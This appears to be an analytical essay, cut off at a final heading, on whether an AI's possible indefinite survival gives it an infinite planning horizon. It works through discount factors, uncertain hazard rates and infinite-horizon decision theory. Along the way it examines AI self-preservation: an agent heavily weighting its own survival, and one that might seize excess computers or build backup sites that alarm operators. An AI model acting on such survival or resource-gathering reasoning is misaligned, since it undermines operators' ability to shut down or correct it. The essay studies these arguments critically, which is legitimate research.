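# Does the possibility of indefinite survival give an AI an infinite planning horizon?

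## The claim, and the three things "horizon" can mean

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often ask what a very capable system would do if it pursued goals of its own. A common answer is that it would gather resources such as energy, matter, computing power and money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defended a strong form of this answer in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that a superintelligent system without serious rivals would have a reason to acquire unlimited resources under an extremely wide range of final goals, because mature technology could put basic resources to almost any use.

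Bostrom's argument does not start from how long the system can live. Another argument for the same conclusion does. People expect to die, so most of them plan a few decades ahead at best. Take away the death, the thought goes, and the planning should stretch out without end. Laid out as a chain:

1. An AI does not age.
2. So it may last indefinitely.
3. So its planning horizon is in effect infinite.
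4. So it values the far future.
5. So it wants resources without limit.

The question here is whether an AI that may last indefinitely therefore values the far future. The premise that an AI does not age is close to true, since operators can copy a program to new hardware whenever the old hardware fails, though they can also switch it off. Whether an agent that values the far future must want unlimited resources is a separate dispute.

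### Lifespan, depth and patience

The inference from indefinite survival to an infinite planning horizon seems more direct than it is because people use "horizon" for three different things. *Possible lifespan* is how long a system could go on existing, whatever it wants or plans. *Planning depth* is the number of steps ahead for which a system actually works out the consequences of its actions. The third is patience, which economists discuss under the name *time preference*. Time preference is how much less, if at all, an agent cares about an outcome merely because it comes later. A *time-neutral* agent has no time preference, so it weighs equal outcomes equally whenever they occur. An agent "cares" about an outcome, in this sense, if the outcome affects how the agent ranks its options, whether or not the agent has feelings.

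These horizons can differ in length. A seventy-year-old engineer who designs a store for nuclear waste may have fifteen years to live, but the point of her work is to protect people a thousand years from now. A thermostat could last for centuries if its owners kept replacing its parts, but it would still only compare the present temperature with a set point.

A delivery scheduler that a company runs year after year is a better example than a thermostat, which arguably isn't an agent. Each morning it plans the day's routes in detail, and it scores a plan only by the parcels that arrive before midnight. It plans well, but it could run for a century without giving the next day any weight.

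A further distinction is between a goal's period of concern, which is the stretch of time the goal is about, and time preference, which is how the agent weighs moments within that stretch. A chess program searches many moves ahead, and if its goal is simply to win, it is time-neutral within the game, since a win on move 80 is worth as much to it as a win on move 20. It gives no weight to anything after the game because its goal doesn't cover that time, not because it is impatient. Someone who says that an AI "values the far future" is making a claim about both its period of concern and its time preference.

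A long search in one domain is also weak evidence of foresight in any other. In *Universal Intelligence*, which proposes a mathematical measure of machine intelligence, Legg and Hutter (2007) point out that if the rules of chess changed, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it, while Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player.

### What survival is for

The chain derives concern for the future from survival, and Bostrom's account of self-preservation reverses that order. He supposes that an agent has a final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake, that "extends some way into the future". If the agent still exists later, it can often act then to make the goal more likely to succeed, so it has a reason now to survive.

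On that reading, an AI's goal determines how long survival is useful to it. Bostrom imagines one AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay and another whose only goal is to calculate decimal places of pi indefinitely. If both ran on the same everlasting hardware, they would have the same possible lifespan. The sand counter's task has an end, but every extra century would be useful to the pi calculator because its task has none.

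Bostrom qualifies this contrast in a note. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could finish making them and then go on checking forever that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if checking uses up nothing the agent values, it has no reason to stop. So a goal that looks finite may keep an agent busy forever. The agent in this example keeps checking because it has some remaining doubt and maximises relentlessly, while a long possible lifespan only gives it the time to do so.

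The chain does hold for one kind of agent, the kind whose final goal is to exist for as long as possible. Such an agent cares about the far future because of its goal, so another agent with the same hardware and possible lifespan might not care about it. Bostrom observes that agents with human-like motivation often value their own survival for its own sake, but he also says that artificial agents need not be built that way.

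An agent's lifespan does not determine how far into the future its concerns extend. Software can make exact copies of itself, and Bostrom suggests that for such agents, preserving the goal might matter more than preserving a particular program. A copy that runs for an hour could use that hour to do preparatory work for copies that will pursue the same goal for years.

### Rewards, discount factors and the effective horizon

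Some notation helps to describe how much an agent cares about later times. Legg and Hutter use reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from numerical feedback. An *agent* is anything that chooses actions based on what it has perceived so far. In each cycle, the environment sends it an observation and a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good its current situation is. In one of their toy examples, the reward is 0.0 for cold, 0.3 for hot and 1.0 for warm. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

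Decision theorists more often speak of *utility*, a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own goal, whether or not the agent receives any signal of it. When outcomes are uncertain, they use *expected utility*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-four chance of a utility of 8, and 0 otherwise, has an expected utility of 2.

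Neither idea yet settles how to compare sooner with later. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* describes the standard model, discounted utility theory, as an extension of expected utility theory to preferences about when outcomes occur. In its simplest form the model has one parameter, the *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 by which the weight of a reward shrinks for each step of delay. The agent then maximises the expected value of

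γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward one step from now, r₂ the reward two steps from now, and so on. Legg and Hutter work the case γ = 0.95. A reward of 0.7 that lies ten steps off counts for about 0.42 today. At a hundred steps it counts for just over 0.004.

An agent's *effective horizon* is the number of steps, counting from now, that carry half of the total weight it gives to the future. With a discount factor of γ, the first n steps carry a share 1 − γⁿ of that weight, so the effective horizon is ln 0.5 / ln γ. For γ = 0.95, this is about 13.5 steps. Legg and Hutter use a rougher measure, 1/(1−γ), which gives 20 steps and covers about 64% of the weight. With γ = 0.99 the two figures are 69 and 100, and with γ = 0.999 they are 693 and 1,000. Both grow without bound as γ approaches 1.

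The formula sums over infinitely many steps, so the agent it describes never dies, yet that agent still places half its weight on the next 13 or 14 steps. An immortal agent with a short horizon is therefore ordinary in this theory, and anyone who argues from endless life to endless concern for the future also has to make a claim about γ.

In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, the better policy depends on that number. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. A second spends 80 cycles exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first has about 90 and the second 36, and the second pulls ahead only after 640 cycles. Even if both agents can run forever, the explorer's policy is worth less than a quarter of the other's when γ = 0.95. It becomes the better policy once γ passes roughly 0.998, an effective horizon of a little over 400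 steps.

Legg and Hutter also write that an agent with γ = 0.95 "will not plan further than about 20 cycles ahead", which conflates planning depth with time preference. Such an agent might be able to work out what will happen at step 500, but it would have little reason to, because a reward there is discounted to less than a hundred-billionth of its full value. Another agent may give step 500 full weight but lack the computing power to plan that far. The two may behave much alike, but more computing power would change the second agent's behavior and barely affect the first's.

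Some weightings make the horizon depend on survival. Legg and Hutter consider replacing γⁱ with 1/i², where i counts cycles from the start of the agent's life. An agent of age k then puts about half of its remaining weight on the next k steps, so it looks further ahead as it gets older. They find this appealing because people seldom plan for many more years than they have already lived. If such an agent never died, its horizon would keep growing. But its horizon at any given time depends on its current age, not on how much longer it could live. At the start, more than half of the total weight is on the first step, however long the agent could survive.

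### Does intelligence bring patience with it?

A defender of the chain could appeal to intelligence instead of lifespan, arguing that perhaps any sufficiently advanced mind would see that a benefit next century is as good as the same benefit today. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which bears directly on this argument, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.

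Bostrom's discussion suggests that time preference, too, can vary freely. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain and pleasure in the normal way, except when they fall on a future Tuesday. This man would always choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on any other day. Parfit thought the preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that and claims only that the man could still be intelligent, since he could be superb at prediction and planning and use those skills to move all his suffering to Tuesdays. If great intelligence can coexist with such an arbitrary attitude to time, it is hard to see why it would rule out a simple preference for sooner over later. Bostrom also treats the discount rate as open, since he lists a rate high enough to discourage investment among the reasons a dominant superintelligence might leave some technology undeveloped.

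The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of goal and intelligence are possible, and Bostrom warns that these need not be easy to build. The thesis does not extend to planning depth, which his definition includes in intelligence. A smarter system will usually foresee more, so its behaviour may become more far-sighted without any change in its time preference.

A possible reply draws on Legg and Hutter, who call limited farsightedness unacceptable in a measure of universal intelligence because for every horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. (A horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but too short for chess.) On a measure like theirs, an agent that always neglects distant rewards scores badly on slow tasks and so counts as less intelligent. That is a reasonable way to build a test, but it doesn't establish what capable systems will want, which the chain of argument depends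 on. A test that scores only results cannot distinguish an agent that is unable to do the slow task from one that could do it but doesn't value the reward.

Refuting the middle of the chain would not refute its conclusion. In another note, Bostrom considers whether an agent that discounts exponentially would at some point stop expanding into space. He answers that it would not, because the agent discounts both the resources it would gain in 100 million years and the resources it would spend then to get them. Its decision depends on the delay between spending resources and getting a return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95 per year, a probe that takes a century to produce a return has to yield about 170 times the resources spent on it. That may be feasible for a machine that copies itself from local materials. For a return after 10,000 years, the required multiple is a number more than 200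 digits long. An impatient agent could therefore keep expanding indefinitely through a series of projects with quick returns, while passing up those with slow ones.

### Early statements of the claim

The link between lifespan and patience came up repeatedly around 2010 and 2011 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI. One post, *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, argued for nearly the opposite of the chain. A mind that ran a million times faster than a brain would live through a subjective year every thirty seconds. Journeys to the stars would seem so long to it, and would mean giving up so many other opportunities, that civilisation would turn inward.

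Several readers replied that a longer lifespan would make up for speed. One granted that such a mind would be very impatient but thought that "living a million times longer seems likely to counterbalance that". Another proposed as a general rule that a machine's "natural" discount rate depends on its expected lifetime, meaning the time until benefits to the machine itself stop, and on the point at which its predictions become no better than guesses. A reply agreed that this probably holds for most agents but conceded that it is hard to show why it always should.

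As the gloss shows, the rule applies to agents that care only about benefits to themselves. Such an agent has nothing to plan for after its death, so a longer expected life raises the limit on its planning horizon. The agent may still plan over a shorter one, as the immortal agent with γ = 0.95 does. If an agent's goals concern the world at large, its lifespan doesn't limit its horizon in this way. Other commenters on the same post made roughly this point, saying that an AI whose goals require a long wait can wait, and that many humans care about a future they will not live to see.

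A more careful version of the claim came from a separate debate on the forum over whether designers should build discounting into a machine at all. One participant listed reasons why living things favour the near future: they may die before a benefit arrives, they grow frail, they predict badly, and they have little influence over distant events. These are all cases of *discounting for uncertainty*, in which a later outcome gets less weight because it may not happen or because the agent cannot affect it. A machine that did not age and seldom broke down could drop several of these reasons, and the participant thought that little reason to discount would then remain.

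This is plausible as a claim about discounting for uncertainty. If the agent also has a time preference, however, the claim doesn't establish that it values the far future, and the participant accepted that anyone could build such an agent. The opponent insisted that some agents, including humans, discount later outcomes simply because they are later, and saw no argument for setting that rate at zero. The exchange also produced a way to tell the two kinds of discounting apart, which is to change the agent's risk of dying and see whether its discounting changes to match. Any discounting that remains when the risk is gone is time preference.

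Even the participant who expected little discounting to remain thought the machine would still run some risk of destruction, for example from the impact of a large celestial body. Because that risk would vary over time, the participant wanted the machine to calculate its discounting from the current risk, with no fixed rate built in.

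## What a chance of lasting indefinitely does to an expected-utility calculation

A machine that discounts the future according to the risks it faces needs the probability that it will still be running at each later date. Not ageing raises these probabilities, but they stay below 1. An operator may shut the machine down or replace it with a newer one. An enemy may attack it, or a fire may destroy the only building that holds it. Retraining is also a risk. Bostrom points out that an agent is more likely to promote its present goals in the future if it still has them then. If engineers rewrite the goals but keep the hardware running, nothing is left to pursue the old goals, just as if they had scrapped the machine.

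The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a system which has survived so far will end. In people it rises with age after childhood. A machine does not age if its hazard rate doesn't rise in this way, whether the rate is high or low. If the rate stays constant at λ, the probability of surviving to time t is e^(−λt), and the mean remaining life is 1/λ, however old the system already is. At λ = 1% a year, a system lasts 100 years on average, with an even chance of reaching year 69 and about 1 chance in 22,000 of reaching year 1,000.

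*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) estimates how long people would live if they didn't age. About 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties in developed countries die each year, mostly from external causes. If medicine could hold everyone at that rate for life, people would live about 1,400 years on average. Bostrom considers the figure conservative, since a mind that ran as software and kept backup copies might last far longer. Even so, someone who never aged would have a finite life expectancy.

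Economists usually build survival into a plan as Yaari (1965) did in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, by multiplying the utility of consumption at each future age by the probability of being alive at that age and by a subjective discount function, which expresses time preference. A time-neutral person sets the discount function to 1 at every age but still gives later years less weight, because they are less likely to be alive then. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* uses such a model, with no discounting beyond the survival probabilities.

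A constant hazard rate therefore acts like a discount factor, γ. At 1% a year, γ is e^(−0.01), or about 0.99, and the effective horizon is 69 years, which is also the median remaining life. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) interprets γ the same way, as the probability that an episode continues for another step. As the hazard rate falls towards zero, γ rises towards 1 and the effective horizon grows without limit.

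So the mathematics partly supports the chain, because a longer expected life does give an agent a longer effective horizon if the agent is time-neutral and values only what happens while it exists. But the chain starts from the claim that an AI *may* last indefinitely. Such an AI doesn't know its hazard rate, so it can't assume the rate is zero, and that uncertainty changes the calculation a great deal.

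### When the hazard rate is unknown

The key result came from research on how people and animals choose between rewards. Many people prefer $50 now to $100 in six months, but don't prefer $50 in three months to $100 in nine, although the wait between payments is the same (Said 2018, *Hyperbolic discounting*). A constant hazard rate can't produce that pattern. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, observed that people choose as if the hazard rate fell with delay, and showed that uncertainty about a constant rate can have this effect.

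The derivation is short. Before the agent has any evidence, it spreads its belief over possible values of λ. Sozou used an exponential distribution with mean k, under which low rates are more likely than high ones. For each possible λ, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt). Averaging these chances, weighted by how likely each λ is, gives

s(t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

With k at 1% a year, the agent has a 50% chance of reaching year 100 and a 9% chance of reaching year 1,000. If the rate were known to be 1%, its chance of reaching year 1,000 would be about 0.005%. The average hazard rate is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from not knowing the rate.

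Expected life changes even more. The expected number of years survived up to year T is 100 × ln(1 + T/100), which is about 240 when T is 1,000 and about 921 when T is one million. Each further tenfold increase in T adds roughly 230 years, so total expected life is infinite, although the sum grows slowly.

Said's explanation is that a deal which has lasted 80 months probably had a low risk of collapse all along, so it is likely to last to month 100 as well. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the formula for updating this belief. In this example, an agent that has survived for t years should expect a hazard rate of 1/(100 + t) a year. After 900 years, the expected rate is 0.1% a year, and the agent has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 years. Its horizon grows with its age, as it does under the 1/i² weighting that Legg and Hutter liked, but here it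 grows because survival is evidence of low risk.

Expected life has no finite value because of how much probability the starting belief gives to rates of destruction close to zero. An exponential distribution with a mean of 1% a year gives about a 1% chance that the true rate is below one in 10,000 a year. If a danger that can never be removed adds one chance in 100,000 of destruction every year to this uncertain rate, expected life becomes finite, at about 634 years. The agent starts with no record of long survival, so its starting belief about very low rates has to come from somewhere else.

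Economists know a similar result about interest rates. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, asked how to weigh the effects of climate change or radioactive waste centuries from now when nobody knows what the interest rate will be. He argued for averaging the discount factors rather than the rates. Suppose 1% and 5% are equally likely. Over 400 years, the first rate shrinks a dollar to about 1.8 cents and the second shrinks it to almost nothing, so the average is about 0.9 cents. Discounting at the average rate of 3% would give a value about 1,500 times smaller. The high-rate case contributes less the further ahead the date is, until only the lowest possible rate matters for comparing one distant date with another.

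The same arithmetic applies to hazard rates as to returns on capital. Nearly all systems with a high hazard rate have ended by year 10,000, so almost any system still running then has a low one. Weitzman allowed the lowest rate to be zero, in which case the chance of survival eventually levels off and never falls to zero. An agent that gives a 1% probability to having no hazard at all must give at least a 1% probability to reaching any date, however remote.

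### A one per cent chance of permanence

Suppose an agent gives a 99% probability to the *risky case*, in which its hazard rate is 1% a year, and a 1% probability to the *permanent case*, in which it is zero. The agent is time-neutral, and each year it exists is worth one unit of utility. The calculation stops at year one million to keep the total finite.

In the risky case the agent lasts 100 years on average, so that case contributes 0.99 × 100 = 99 expected years. The permanent case contributes 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. The total is 10,099 expected years, and about 99% of it comes from the permanent case, which the agent considers very unlikely.

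The expected number of years depends heavily on where the counting stops:

| Counted up to year | Hazard rate known to be 1% | Exponential belief with a mean of 1% | 99% risky case, 1% permanent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 69 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 240 | 109 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 462 | 199 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 921 | 10,099 |

The agent with the small chance of permanence has a 50% chance of being gone by year 70, almost the same as if it knew its hazard rate was 1%. Yet its effective horizon is about 495,000 years. An action that made every year after year 1,000 1% better would be worth about 100 units to it, slightly more than the total value it expects from the risky case.

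This is the best version of the argument that an agent should care about the far future because it might survive that long. It applies even if the agent doesn't expect a long life. An agent that planned only for the decades it was most likely to last would be making a mistake by the standards of expected utility.

The hazard rate in the permanent case also doesn't have to be exactly zero. At one in 100 million a year, that case would still contribute about 9,950 expected years. But at one in 10,000 a year, its contribution drops to about 100, roughly the same as the risky case. So the argument depends on a 1% chance that the hazard rate stays far below one in 10,000 a year for a very long time. Weitzman made a similar allowance for interest rates, noting that a low rate that lasts a very long time but not forever would still determine the discounting of far-distant centuries, though not of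 the millennia beyond them.

Is a 1% chance of such safety reasonable? Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argue in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, a paper about why humans see no aliens, that mature civilisations which have spread through space have probably minimised their risks and so have little reason to discount. They add that short-lived members of such a civilisation may still discount heavily. Spreading out does help, because a single disaster is unlikely to destroy many widely separated copies. But the argument applies to a civilisation that has already spread. An AI in one company's data centre would have to include in its 1% the chance of ever reaching that position.

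### What the argument requires

The calculation also assumes that value accrues with time, so a longer life can hold more of it; that the agent has no time preference; that its utility has no ceiling; that the value depends on its own survival; and that what it does now affects the far future. If any of these assumptions is false for an agent, it may have the same 1% chance of permanence and draw no conclusion from it about the year 500,000.

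Indefinite survival lengthens an agent's planning horizon only if value accrues with time, which is easiest to see in an agent whose only goal is to file a report by noon today. If it is nine in the morning and the hazard rate is 1% a year, the chance that something will end the agent before the deadline is about three in a million. Learning that it was permanent would raise its probability of success by that amount, but would give it no reason to plan past noon.

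Later time is worth very little to the agent in Bostrom's paperclip example, even though it keeps checking that it has made exactly 32 paperclips. Its goal is finite but has no deadline, so there is always time for another check. Suppose that after its first inspection it sees a 1% chance that something is wrong, and that it can fix any fault it finds. All the later checks together can raise its probability of success by at most one percentage point, whether they take a week or a million years. Bostrom has the agent keep checking on the condition that no alternative has a higher expected utility, so a second goal with a modest value could stop the checking.

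A deadline doesn't make an agent harmless. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence that cared only about one small region of space would have a reason to gather resources from outside it, to calculate better uses for the region and build stronger defences around it. The same reasoning applies to a small region of time. An agent with a noon deadline might take over far more computers at eleven than its task seems to need, to make success slightly more likely, even if it gave no weight to anything after noon.

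Time preference can also undo the example, since even a small constant rate would put a limit on what the permanent case can contribute.

The effect of a ceiling on utility depends on how soon the agent gets close to it. Suppose that a life of T years has a utility of 1 − e^(−T/c), so that the ceiling is 1 and the agent gets 63% of the way there in c years. If c is 100, the permanent case contributes only about 2% of the agent's expected utility, and the agent will give it little weight. The share rises to 10% if c is 1,000 and 91% if c is 100,000, and the two cases contribute equally when c is around 9,800. A bounded utility function therefore does not by itself prevent long horizons, because an agent that needs 100,000 years to get most of what it wants will behave much like one with no ceiling.

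If others can serve an agent's goal, the calculation should use how long the goal will be served rather than how long the agent will last. For example, a series of AI systems might all pursue the same goal, each with a hazard rate of 1% a year and a 99.9% chance of being followed by a successor that keeps the goal. The series would run through 1,000 systems on average, so the goal would be served for about 100,000 years, although each system would last only a century on average.

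An agent in this series has good reason to think about the distant future because of its goal and the reliability of the handovers. If the first system learned that it would itself last forever, this would matter only to the extent that the system would serve the goal better than its successors would have.

The assumption that present acts affect the far future is the least obvious of the five, because it doesn't appear in the calculation of expected years. A decision depends on the differences between options, so the far future matters only to the extent that the agent can change it. If an agent can expect 10,000 units of value in the distant future whichever option it picks, those units cancel out, and a difference of 5 units this afternoon determines which option is better.

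Many effects also fade. Suppose an agent can improve its situation now, but the improvement shrinks by 1% a year as circumstances change. In the permanent case, the improvement is worth 100 times its first-year value. In the risky case, it is worth only 50 times that value, because the agent may also stop existing. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives 1 and 49.5, so the permanent case contributes about 2% of the total. Almost all of the value of this act lies in the first few centuries, even though the agent has the same beliefs, lifespan and time-neutral preferences as before.

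Survival is an important exception, because the effects of death don't fade with time. If an agent knows that its hazard rate is 1% a year, a one-off risk of death of one in 1,000 shortens its expected life by a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. For the agent with a 1% chance of permanence, the same risk means an expected loss of 10.1 years, about a hundred times as much. That agent should refuse a gamble that an otherwise identical agent would take for two months' benefit. So if an agent values its own continued existence or something that only it can provide, the far future will affect what it does today, mainly by making it cautious. I expect this effect to appear well before any detailed plan for the year 500,000, since the agent can avoid a danger now without knowing what it will do with the time.

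### Tiny chances of an enormous life

A stronger version of the argument replaces the 1% with any chance above zero, on the grounds that immortality would be valuable enough to outweigh everything else an agent could want, however unlikely it is. Infinite value raises problems of its own, but very large finite values lead to nearly the same conclusion. A one in 10²⁰ chance of living for 10⁵⁰ years adds 10³⁰ expected years, which makes an ordinary life of a century negligible by comparison.

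An agent that reasoned like this would give up any certain benefit, such as a thousand good years, for a slightly higher chance of lasting almost forever. Many people take this strange behavior as evidence that the reasoning is flawed. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2021) explains why the flaw is hard to identify.

An agent that is certain to live 100 years could swap that for a 99.9% chance of living ten times as long. It could then make the same kind of swap repeatedly, each time multiplying the length by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks good, but after 20,000 of them the agent has about two chances in a billion of an unimaginably long life, and will otherwise get nothing.

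Beckstead and Thomas show that there are only three possible responses, all unattractive. Under a *reckless* theory, an agent accepts every trade in the series, and so gives up a sure thing for a minute chance of something enormous. Under a *timid* theory, the agent refuses a trade at some point, and so turns down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The third response is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

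An agent that maximises expected years of life, with no ceiling on its utility, is reckless in this sense, while an agent whose utility has a ceiling is timid. With c = 100, the bounded agent above gets 99.995% of its maximum utility from a guaranteed life of 1,000 years, so it would refuse to trade that life for a 99.9% chance of any longer one, even one of 10⁵⁰ years.

The paradox matters less for the 99%/1% example, because 1% is not a tiny probability. People insure their houses against much less likely events. Someone who thinks agents should ignore chances of one in 10²⁰ can still accept that a 1% chance of lasting a million years deserves great weight.

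The bolder version is also hard to apply. An agent guided by chances of one in 10²⁰ has to compare them across its options, and almost any act might raise its chance of near-permanence in one way and lower it in another. Building a backup site, for example, might protect the agent from a fire, or it might alarm the operators and lead them to shut it down. An agent may have some evidence about which effect is larger when the chances are around 1%, but it has practically none at one in 10²⁰, so the enormous expected values may give it no usable guidance.

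Philosophers disagree about which of the three responses is right, but predicting an AI's behavior doesn't require resolving that disagreement. The prediction depends on how the particular system ranks its options. Both the reckless and the timid agent are possible, and either could run on hardware that lasts forever, so an AI's lifespan doesn't determine which of them it will resemble.

### How long anything could last

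How far into the future the calculation should extend depends partly on physics. In 1979, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that life might go on forever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. Krauss and Starkman describe his proposal and argue against it in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*.

Dyson assumed that a living thing could be rebuilt to run at a lower temperature, with all its processes slowed in proportion. At half the temperature it would think half as fast but use energy at a quarter of the rate, so each thought would take half as much energy. But as the creature got colder, the heat it could radiate would fall faster than the heat it produced, so below some temperature it would warm up again. Dyson's solution was for it to hibernate for a growing share of the time, while continuing to radiate heat. If its temperature fell at the right pace, it could have an infinite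 amount of experience on a finite supply of energy.

Krauss and Starkman object that this scheme cannot work if, as observations suggest, empty space has a constant energy density that makes the universe's expansion accelerate. Such a universe has a faint background radiation whose temperature never drops below a fixed minimum, so the cooling has to stop there. They also doubt the scheme would work in other expanding universes, because something has to wake the sleeper, and any alarm clock needs power and will eventually break.

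Their most general argument is that a civilisation can do only a finite amount of computing, apart from shuffling the same data forever. A computer can in principle work with almost no loss of energy if it never erases anything. But a finite system has a finite memory, so it must eventually erase old data to make room for new, and erasing uses energy. They argue that a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy in any expanding universe.

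Their one exception is that strong gravitational effects might allow a civilisation to create new universes or send information into them, which they call "vastly more speculative" than the rest of their discussion. Literal immortality therefore depends on physics that nobody has established. This doesn't prove it impossible, and an agent might reasonably give it a small probability, which brings back the problem of tiny chances.

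A very long finite life needs no such physics. Krauss and Starkman put the limits they derive at more than 10⁵⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ years, though they warn that the death of stars and the possible instability of matter may cause problems much sooner. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that the background radiation will approach its final temperature in about 1.4 trillion years, and that erasing a bit will then take so little energy that a given supply could power up to 10³⁰ times as much computation as it can today. Erasing a bit will always take some energy, so the total amount of computation remains finite.

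Their paper also proposes that a civilisation which wants to compute as much as possible should store its energy until the universe is colder. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) disputes this, arguing that a civilisation can already dispose of the entropy from its computations in other physical systems and gains nothing in that respect by waiting. If Sandberg and colleagues are right, a time-neutral agent that values computation should save nearly everything for a period hundreds of billions of years away or more, but it has no such reason to wait if their critics are right. So even for an agent that meets all five assumptions, how much effort it should direct at the distant future depends partly on thermodynamics.

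Physical limits of this kind set how long a system could last if nothing else went wrong. To have an even chance of lasting 10⁵⁰ years, a system would need an average hazard rate below one in 10⁵⁰ a year, counting attacks, accidents, design faults and changes to its goals. Its own survival record could hardly justify belief in a rate that low. Under the exponential belief used above, a century without mishap lowers the expected hazard rate only from 1% to 0.5% a year, and a million years would lower it to about one in a million. To be confident of a much lower rate, an agent would need a theory of every threat it could meet, including those it had never encountered.

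## Why a literally infinite horizon breaks the calculation

Every calculation so far has included something that keeps it finite, such as a hazard rate, a discount factor or a final year. Taken literally, the chain's third step describes an agent with no such limit. In the standard mathematics, that agent often cannot choose between its options, and in some situations it puts off acting forever and gets nothing.

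### Totals and averages

If a time-neutral agent is certain to exist forever, a policy that earns it a reward of 1 at every step and a policy that earns it 0.001 both have infinite totals, so the total gives it no reason to prefer the first. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) introduces discounting, which makes the agent prioritize the present over the future, because a sum of rewards over infinitely many steps may have no finite value.

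A chance of permanence causes the same trouble. Suppose each year of existence is worth one unit and the agent could raise its chance of lasting forever from 1% to 99%. If the count stops at year one million, this is worth about 980,000 units. Without a stopping point, the expected total is infinite either way, so the calculation shows no gain. Totals can be infinite even with no chance of permanence. Under the exponential belief about hazard rates in the last section, the agent is certain to end eventually, but its expected life is infinite.

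Dividing by time solves part of the problem. The first policy has a long-run average of 1 and the second an average of 0.001, so an agent that maximises the average prefers the first. But no finite stretch of behaviour affects an average over infinite time, as Hutter pointed out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). An agent that wasted a million years and then behaved perfectly would have the same average as one that behaved perfectly from the start. The same holds after the million years, so an agent that cares only about the average never has a reason to start behaving well.

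The average reward can also fail to converge. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, considers rewards that come in runs, each twice as long as the one before: one step at 1, two at 0, four at 1, eight at 0, and so on. The running average swings between about one third and two thirds forever, so there is no long-run average to maximise.

Economists who study unlimited futures have a partial remedy in *overtaking criteria*, which rank one stream of rewards above another if, from some date on, its running total stays ahead. They rank 1 per step above 0.001 per step, and they treat the wasted million years as a loss because the running total never catches up. But they can't rank every pair. If one stream gives 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0… and another gives 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2…, the lead changes at every step. Hutter discusses a related measure, *differential gain*, which adds up how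 far a policy's rewards run ahead of a long-run average. He accepts an infinite result, but the sum may also swing back and forth without settling.

### Immortal agents are lazy

Even an agent that can rank all its options may have no best one. In an example from Hutter's 2006 paper, an agent can wait as long as it likes and then act once. If it acts at step k, it receives its only reward, (k − 1)/k. The reward is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10, and 0.999 at step 1,000. Waiting one more step always increases the reward slightly, so an agent that wants the largest total keeps waiting and receives nothing, although it could have had a reward as close to 1 as it liked.

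A known finite life removes the problem. An agent that will exist for exactly 100 steps does best by waiting until the last one, when it collects 0.99. The best moment to act comes later as the lifespan grows, so the best plan approaches always waiting. In an endless life, there is no best moment to act, and always waiting is the worst plan.

The reward in this example is always less than 1, so the problem doesn't come from infinite totals. An overtaking criterion doesn't solve it. The criterion correctly ranks acting at any step above never acting, but it also ranks each step below the next, so no step is best. The agent could avoid the problem by accepting a reward close enough to 1. For example, if it accepted anything within 0.001 of 1, it could act at step 1,000.

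Hutter's other example, under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy", concerns work and holidays. After √l days of work in a row, an agent can take l days off. Each day off gives a reward of 1, and each day of work gives 0. Ten days of work earn a hundred days off, and a hundred days of work earn ten thousand, so one long spell of work earns more time off than several short ones. If the agent's life lasts m days, its best plan is to work for s days and rest for the remaining s², where s + s² = m. In a life of 10,100 days, it works for 100 and has 10,000 off. Alternating two days of work with four days of rest would give it about 6,730 days off.

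If the agent lives forever, it always does better by working a little longer before its holiday starts, so it never takes the holiday. By contrast, an agent that forever alternates two days of work with four days of rest has two of every three days off.

Planning for a very long finite life is only safe if the agent knows how long that life will be. The best plan for a life of a trillion days begins with about a million days of work, which is more than 2,700 years. If an operator switched the agent off in year 2,000, it would have earned nothing. If its life instead had a 1% chance of ending each day, the agent should work for 11 days, take 121 off and start again.

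An infinite horizon fails in these examples, but they don't show that it always fails. The work example is unusual because a reward today can depend on what the agent did arbitrarily long ago. Hutter conjectured, without proof, that an agent with an infinite horizon would behave correctly in more ordinary environments.

### The procrastination paradox

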